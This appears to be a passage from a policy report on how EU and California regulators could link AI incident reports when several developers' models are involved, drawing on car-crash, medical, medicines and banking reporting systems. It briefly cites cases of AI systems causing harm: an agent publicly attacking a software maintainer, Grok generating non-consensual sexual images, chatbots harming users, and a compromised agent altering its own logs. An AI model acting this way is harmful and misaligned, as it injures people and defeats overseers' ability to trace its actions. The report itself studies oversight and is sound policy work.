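### No duty to combine reports

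Other jurisdictions also lack a duty to combine incident reports. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, the UK, India, Brazil and Japan, as they stood on 30 July 2026. They left out the United States and China. They found 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of incident reporting, but none requires anyone to combine reports from different providers or compare them across models.

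Under each of these provisions, a single organisation reports on something it controls, such as a provider's model or a deployer's use of it. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the EU comes closest to a complete system but still gets only "a provider-by-provider view". If the same failure appears in several companies' models, or several companies' products harm the same group of people, no authority is responsible for combining the evidence. The nearest thing to an exception directs a supervisor to understand the full range of models that its licensed firms develop and use, but it covers only one sector and relies on voluntary reports.

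Most of these 20 places would have few reports to combine. Ten have no reporting duty of their own, though France and Germany are bound by the EU's. Outside the EU, no provider has a binding duty in force to report serious AI incidents. Most of the 27 provisions also do not specify what triggers a report, when it is due, or both. Schwab and colleagues therefore warn against using the number of reports to measure the number of serious incidents.

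The finding concerns only what the rules require, so staff at the AI Office are still free to compare two reports that look alike.

California goes slightly further than the 20 jurisdictions. SB 53 requires OES to aggregate information about incidents from different developers, though not to identify reports that describe the same incident.

### Grouping incidents by cause

Reports of different events can also belong together because the events had the same cause. Gomez and colleagues set out eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. Under the fourth, assessors check whether an incident shares a cause with earlier ones within a set period. The cause can be technical, contextual, or a capability of the model. If there is a shared cause, the assessors judge the severity of the whole group together.

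They tested the criteria on ten cases. For each case, they asked whether the criteria would have led to escalation, at which step, and what evidence would have been available at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected or the data that developers could provide, to see which changes affected the answer.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Escalate: countries need to coordinate | State-sponsored hacking with Anthropic's Claude; sexual deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; Russian disinformation planted in chatbots' training data |
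| Alert: share information or offer support | An exposed database at Moltbook, an agent platform; an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
| Discard: no international response | An alleged ricin plot; military targeting; a company's alleged failure to warn authorities about a violent user |

Two of the cases met the criteria for escalation only when incidents were grouped. At its peak, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimated that a single image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, below the 4 needed for escalation, while the millions of images together would rate 4 or 5. Similarly, no single conversation with a chatbot would have counted as a severe incident, but the psychological harm across conversations met the criteria.

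The decision to escalate these two cases relied partly on the researchers' judgment. When they applied the severity scale's numerical descriptions, neither case reached level 4 in any one category of harm. Each reached level 3 in several categories, but the criteria have no rule for combining categories. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently and that ten cases cannot represent every kind of risk.

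The test also began with incidents that were already public, so it shows what an assessor might do with a known case but not whether reports would have brought the case to light. This is a serious limit when an incident involves several developers, because each may hold only part of the evidence. Gomez and colleagues note that matching incidents across providers is hard in practice, though they think companies could share anonymised data.

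Another obstacle, in the psychological harm case, is that the developers' figures are not comparable. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe potential for what it calls disempowerment in fewer than one in 1,000. A regulator with both figures could not add them up, because the first counts people, the second counts conversations, and the companies were measuring different things.

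Even complete data from every developer would not always reveal a shared cause. In the last of the five escalated cases, a network of more than 280 websites planted Russian disinformation where AI developers would collect it as training data. An audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that ten major chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time. Each developer could have reported its own chatbot's false answers. But according to Gomez and colleagues, intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian operations, which the AI companies' own records would not have revealed.

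Grouping reports by cause would not correct the count of events, and could distort it further if a regulator treated each group as one event. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models apparently targeted the same real website because of a mistake in Irregular's test, so two reports would have described two events with one cause. If criminals used both companies' models to break into one hospital, two reports would describe a single event. A regulator that wants to learn from both cases has to record the event and the cause separately.

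### Several developers in one database entry

Public incident databases avoid some of these problems because they organise their entries by event. Mengesha and colleagues explain that in the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, one entry gathers articles from different news outlets about the same incident. Ten articles about one accident therefore count as one incident, and the entry can name every company involved.

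In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the records of these two databases with those of a third, the AIAAIC Repository. They merged duplicates and counted each event or continuing episode, including any later lawsuits, as one incident, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Their work suggests that researchers can match records without a shared identifier when the entries describe events in detail and name the companies, which the short descriptions sent to OES need not do.

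A capture–recapture estimate of all AI incidents, based on the overlap between the databases, would be too low. The databases rely heavily on news coverage, so an event in one is more likely to be in another. Comparing developers' reports with a public database would have a milder form of the same problem, because signatories of the EU Code must search such databases for incidents involving their own models.

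Many incidents never reach a database. Mengesha and colleagues list six steps before an incident is entered: somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it, and then the report has to be picked up by the database and judged to fit its definition. The losses compound, so if 80% of incidents passed each step, only about 26% would pass all six. Sudden and dramatic harms reported in English are the most likely to reach a database. An incident involving several developers' models is more likely to be lost at the second step, because people may blame the product they can see and never learn which models were behind it.

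An entry can also cover more than one event. Of the 12 entries on chatbots and self-harm that Mengesha and colleagues found for 2025, six described individual people and three described safety tests. The other three were composite accounts, including one based on OpenAI's statement about its users, and they probably cover most of the estimated thousands of cases. This makes yearly totals hard to interpret. Schwab and colleagues cite a rise in the AI Incident Database from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025, but treat it as a sign of a trend rather than a complete picture.

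There appears to be no published count of database entries that involve models from two or more developers. Allmendinger and colleagues note that some incidents involve more than one company, such as a provider and a deployer, but these companies supplied or used a system and did not necessarily train a model. The databases' labels are also hard to use for such a count. For example, the AI Incident Database listed both Meta and the hackers who had exploited a Meta system as that system's deployers.

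Searching for entries that name two companies would miscount the incidents involving several developers' models. The search would include an incident with a chatbot that a bank bought from a developer, although only one model was involved. It would also miss an incident with a product that uses three developers' models if journalists knew the product only by its brand name.

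## How could reports of one event be joined?

Regulators of cars, medical devices, medicines and banks already receive reports from several companies about the same event. The AI Office and OES could use similar methods to connect these reports or avoid duplicates.

### Crash reports on automated cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving since 2021. Its Standing General Order names more than 100 companies, including carmakers, developers of driving software and fleet operators. At first, the manufacturer, the software developer and the operator of one car might each have had to report the same crash. NHTSA therefore warned that the total number of reports was "not a meaningful safety metric".

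NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines involvement in a way that would suit interacting AI agents. Under the order, a car is involved in a crash if it hits something, or if its steering, braking or acceleration contributes to another vehicle's crash. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide, the robotaxi is involved, even if it touched neither car and its software worked as designed. A similar rule for AI would cover the pharmacy's and the wholesaler's agents in the insulin example.

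NHTSA links reports of the same crash by generating a "Same Incident ID" from the information in each report, according to its *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), so a company need not know that another has reported. From 2023, the form also had a field for naming other companies that had reported the crash or should report it.

NHTSA's identifier seems to work well. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) studied crashes of cars that can do all the driving themselves, at least in some conditions. After Jang removed old versions of reports and out-of-scope crashes, 3,031 reports of 2,668 distinct crashes remained, so 363 reports (12%) were duplicates. The identifier linked 149 groups of reports from Cruise and General Motors and 139 from Waymo and Transdev, a transport operator. It failed to link only five pairs, whose descriptions cited each other's report numbers. There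 may be a few more, since a missed pair without such a reference would be harder to find.

Crashes are easier to match than most AI incidents because each has a place, a time and a vehicle identification number. But NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that if the vehicle number is missing or wrong, the incident identifier can be too.

An identifier also doesn't help with a crash that nobody reports. A company's time to report starts when it hears of an alleged crash from any source, even a newspaper. But NHTSA notes that a carmaker whose cars transmit little data may hear of a crash only if the owner contacts it. Developers of downloadable models have the same problem.

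### Why NHTSA ended most duplicate reports

Since 16 June 2025, NHTSA has required only one company to report a crash when several are responsible for the same vehicle or its equipment, unless another has materially different information. Each company must still make sure that somebody has reported the crash. NHTSA encourages a company that files a second report to cite the first report's number, but does not require it.

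NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that duplicate reports had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion when staff did not immediately see that a report described a known crash. It estimates that all the changes to the order cut the companies' work from 31,319 to 19,208 hours a year, but does not estimate how much of the reduction came from ending duplicates.

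That saving may have been small. Auto Innovators (2021), a trade association, had warned that a single crash could lead to four reports, one from a carmaker and three from suppliers, and expected duplicates to at least double the total. Jang's 12% is far lower, but it covers fully automated driving, and the association was discussing driver assistance.

IIHS (2026), a road-safety institute funded by insurers, told NHTSA that duplicate records often contain different information, though some may be updates to earlier reports. It wanted NHTSA to mark one primary record for each crash, or combine the records, and to ensure that the identifiers are never missing. One good account may be enough for NHTSA to open an investigation, but researchers such as those at IIHS need an accurate count and the most complete facts. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to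 the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), the agency is keeping the order unchanged for now and plans to make it a permanent regulation.

### Medical devices, medicines and banks

Under the European Commission's guidelines on medical device vigilance, written for the directives that preceded the current regulation, each manufacturer should report an incident that results from the combined use of different manufacturers' devices. Suppose one company's infusion pump and another's tubing together give a patient an overdose. Both companies report, and the EU's standard form has fields for other devices in use at the time, so the authority can use either report to find the other. The drawback is that one event leads to two reports and two investigations. Authorities also have a formal procedure for coordinating their assessments of a cluster of incidents, but under Article 89 of the Medical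 Devices Regulation it concerns devices from the same manufacturer.

Medicines regulators expect duplicate reports and look for them after they arrive. Suppose a patient who takes three companies' drugs collapses. The doctor tells one company, the patient tells another and the hospital tells the national regulator. Both companies and the regulator may then send EudraVigilance, the EU's database of side effects, separate reports that list all three drugs as suspects. The international format for these reports includes a worldwide case number that later senders should keep, but the number can't connect reports that began separately. Software therefore compares details such as the patient's age and sex, the drugs, the reactions and the dates. Staff check the likely matches and combine confirmed duplicates into a master case, while the original reports stay on file.

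Software can match reports without cooperation between companies, but it makes mistakes. Norén, Orre and Bate (2005) tested matching software on the World Health Organization's database of drug side effects. Given a report known to have a duplicate, the software picked the right match 94.7% of the time. When it had to decide which pairs of reports were duplicates, it found 63% of the duplicates, and 71% of the pairs it flagged were correct. Errors of that size would make a capture–recapture estimate of unreported AI incidents unreliable. Side-effect reports also have many standard fields to compare, whereas California's AI form has almost none.

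The EU's financial resilience law, DORA, groups incidents by cause. Under its detailed rules, a bank must treat several minor computer failures as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the thresholds for a major incident. Banks check for such patterns every month, but each bank looks only at its own failures. If one faulty cloud service causes a single minor failure at each of ten banks, none of them has to report it under this rule.

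Under DORA's reporting rules, a supplier whose failure causes a major incident at several banks in one country may file one report for all of them if the authority permits it. A single report saves work and shows the common cause, but the company at fault writes it. A similar rule for AI could have allowed Irregular to file one report about its faulty test on behalf of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

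### An event number for every report

The simplest option for AI is to keep the reporting duty on every developer and add a shared event number. In the earlier example of the hospital break-in, the first developer reports on 6 March. The AI Office could reply with an event number, which the developer would pass to the hospital and the police. When the police call the second developer on 20 March, they would give it the number to put on its own report. The AI Office could then match the two reports by number, without comparing their descriptions.

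The second developer may report before it hears of any reference number, and the AI Office would then have two numbers for one break-in. Staff would have to match the reports, so the form should also have fields for the victim, the period of the attack, any accounts involved, and any other companies' models that the developer knows or suspects were used. The AI Office should link the reports rather than merge them, keeping the originals as medicines regulators do, so that it can undo a mistaken link.

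An event number would solve the counting problem for incidents that at least two developers report, and it would take very little effort. It would not help a developer that never learns of the incident.

### One report for everyone

Regulators could instead follow NHTSA's 2025 rule and accept one company's report for every company involved. This would prevent most double counting and spare the other developers the paperwork. But NHTSA's rule applies to companies responsible for the same vehicle or its equipment. In AI, the closest parallel is a downstream provider and the developer whose model is in its product. Two developers whose agents provoke each other are more like the makers of two cars that collide, who can't report for each other under the rule.

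The exception for materially different information would also apply in nearly every AI case, because each developer holds the logs of its own model. One developer's account may be inadequate, because a developer could test its own model and find little wrong even when the combined system is unsafe. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief from the Mila research institute in Quebec, cites an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when the models worked separately.

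A lead reporter may also fail to report. NHTSA can seek penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, which gives every company a reason to check that somebody has reported. But SB 53 has no civil penalty for smaller frontier developers. A joint report signed by both developers would be safer than excusing one of them from reporting, and would probably satisfy both laws as they stand.

### A report from the company that combined the models

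When a product chains several models, the downstream provider can name them all. A form for Article 73 reports could require the provider to list each model, its version and the request numbers involved, and to send each developer the relevant entries. In the doctor's surgery case, the three developers could then find the call among millions of others.

According to Nugteren, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 on high-risk classification treat components that together influence a high-risk decision as a single AI system, and do the same for agents whose linked actions serve one high-risk purpose. A company therefore couldn't avoid its duties by describing its product as three separate tools.

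Nugteren notes that the guidelines do not cover agents that interact under separate companies' control. Nobody assembled the pharmacy's and the wholesaler's agents into a product, and only the man himself connected the three chatbots he consulted at home. A downstream provider may also want to hide which models it buys. It could name them only to the regulator, which would then have to contact the developers.

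### An alert from the regulator

A regulator that learns a second model was involved could tell that model's developer, and the developer's time to report under the Code of Practice would then start. This is the only option that directly addresses the most common reason developers don't report in the EU examples, which is that they don't know their model was involved.

The alert would have to be specific enough for a developer to search its records. After the hospital break-in, the AI Office could send the criminals' account names and email addresses, and the dates of the attack, to every developer whose model might have been used. Only those that found a match would report. An alert would not have helped the developer of the mid-sized model in the payroll theft, because the police found no trace of that model.

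An alert needn't name the developer that reported first, its model or the safeguards that failed. Developers may otherwise object that reporting first would expose their problems to a competitor. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep trade secrets confidential, which limits what an alert may contain but probably does not prohibit one.

Nugteren recommends that the Commission and the AI Office set out when several providers should investigate an incident together, the minimum information they should share, and the AI Office's role when the incident crosses borders. Nugteren also recommends voluntary pilots to test what the providers could disclose afterwards. Such coordination would help most when each model worked as designed, because only the combined records would show what went wrong.

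### Identifiers for agents and common logs

Nugteren also wants agents to carry verifiable identifiers, so that investigators can establish which ones took part in an interaction. Suppose the pharmacy's and the wholesaler's agents both record each other's identifier and a shared number for every order. After the shortage, an investigator could match the two logs by order number and see that each warning set off a larger order. The shared numbers matter because sorting entries by time alone could put an order before the warning that caused it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a study of security incidents involving agents, mentions the underlying problem that computers' clocks disagree.

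Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to list what such records should contain, including who first requested an action, whose permissions each agent used, the messages between agents and the communication protocol. The AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems don't specifically require any of these. They do require companies to keep logs for at least six months, but the researchers warn that this may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent gradually.

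Criminals will not label their agents honestly, and a compromised agent may alter its own logs. Common logs are therefore better suited to accidents between legitimate companies than to attacks. They are also easiest to introduce where organisations have already agreed on rules. For example, an online marketplace could refuse agents without identifiers, but nobody can do that across the open internet. Nugteren proposes that European standards bodies develop the identifiers and logging requirements, and wants pilots before they become mandatory.

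### Reports from people outside the companies

A hospital, a pharmacist or a researcher may be the first to see that two companies' models were involved. California already lets the public report incidents, but OES need not read those reports. For the EU, Nugteren recommends a way for users, researchers and civil society groups to submit evidence of suspected incidents between agents. The Commission has worked on a confidential tool for whistleblowers, but Fernández Ashman and colleagues found no clear link between that tool and the incident reporting rules.

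An open channel will attract mistaken and malicious reports, including some from competitors. NHTSA has similar problems with consumer complaints but still uses them, along with police reports and news stories, to check whether companies are reporting the crashes they should. The AI Office could likewise treat outside reports as a reason to ask questions rather than as proof. Each outside report should also get an event number, because an outsider who names both companies may provide the only link between their reports.

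### What developers already share

The largest developers have a channel of their own. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities and flaws in frontier models, such as ways around their safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to misuse or break into the models;
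- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

The agreement could help with the hospital break-in, because one member could warn another about the criminals. It would probably not help with the surgery's dropped word or the clinic's wrong dose, which involve neither an attacker nor a dangerous capability. The agreement is voluntary, binds only its members, and does not give regulators the information that members share.

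Little is publicly known about how members have used it. The best-documented warning between developers since then came in July 2026 through the testing company Irregular, and it worked because Anthropic and OpenAI both happened to use that company.

EU and US competition law restricts rivals from exchanging information that could weaken competition, such as information about prices, customers or future products. Technical details of an attack are much less sensitive. In 2014, the US competition authorities stated that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An attacker's account name is close to that kind of information, but a list of the customers who use both companies' models is not. Developers could avoid most of the antitrust risk by sending the details through the regulator instead of directly to each other.

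### Secrecy, blame and cost

Confidentiality rules can be narrower than California's. NHTSA publishes crash reports every month and lets companies claim business secrecy for only three items: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written description. AI incident reports may deserve more protection, because a description of a successful attack can help others repeat it. That is a reason to keep the description secret, but it doesn't apply to the number of incidents that involve several developers' models.

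Even from published totals, a company can learn about other reports. If OES published a total of 12 reports, a company that had filed 11 would know that someone else had filed one. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that somebody could do this deliberately, by filing carefully crafted reports and combining them with published totals to learn about a competitor's incident. OES could reduce the risk by publishing ranges or leaving out very small numbers.

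Fear of blame may be harder to overcome. The European Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a victim's lawyer could still use the facts in it. A developer may be especially reluctant to name another developer's model if that looks like shifting the blame, or if the other developer may do the same in return. The form could ask only which models were involved and leave questions of fault to the investigation.

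Pustozerova and colleagues suggest an approach to Article 73 similar to EU aviation rules, which combine mandatory reporting with non-punitive treatment and the removal of identifying details. But the aviation rules mainly protect pilots, engineers and other staff, so they do not fully address a company's fear of being sued. A regulator must also match reports before it removes identifying details, because it needs those details to match them.

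The cost of duplicate reports is a weaker objection. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes two hours, or about $250 of staff time. A report that explains how an AI model contributed to a break-in will take far longer, but even 100 times the cost would be $25,000, which is trivial for the largest developers, though it could matter to a start-up. Duplicates also take up the regulator's staff time, but much of that time is spent working out which reports belong together, and an event number would reduce that work.

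### New law or a new form?

Several of these changes would need no legislation.

| Change | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Event number and a question about other models | New template; an update to the Code to make the answer a commitment | New form; probably no new law |
| One developer's report excuses the others | New law | New law |
| Downstream provider reports and names every model | New form for high-risk systems; new law for other products | New law |
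| Regulator alerts the other developers | Probably possible now; new law to make it a duty | New law to share reports with developers or demand answers |
| Identifiers for agents and common logs | Voluntary standards; new law to require them of everyone | Voluntary standards; new law to require them of everyone |
| Channel for outsiders | New channel; no new law | Channel exists; new law to make OES review the reports |

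In the EU, an event number and a specific alert would work well together. The alert would prompt the second developer to investigate, and the number in it would connect the two reports. For high-risk products, the AI Office could use the downstream provider's list of models to identify whom to alert. In California, OES could first add the number and the question to its form, but if a developer then named a competitor's model, the Legislature would still have to act before OES could make the competitor answer.
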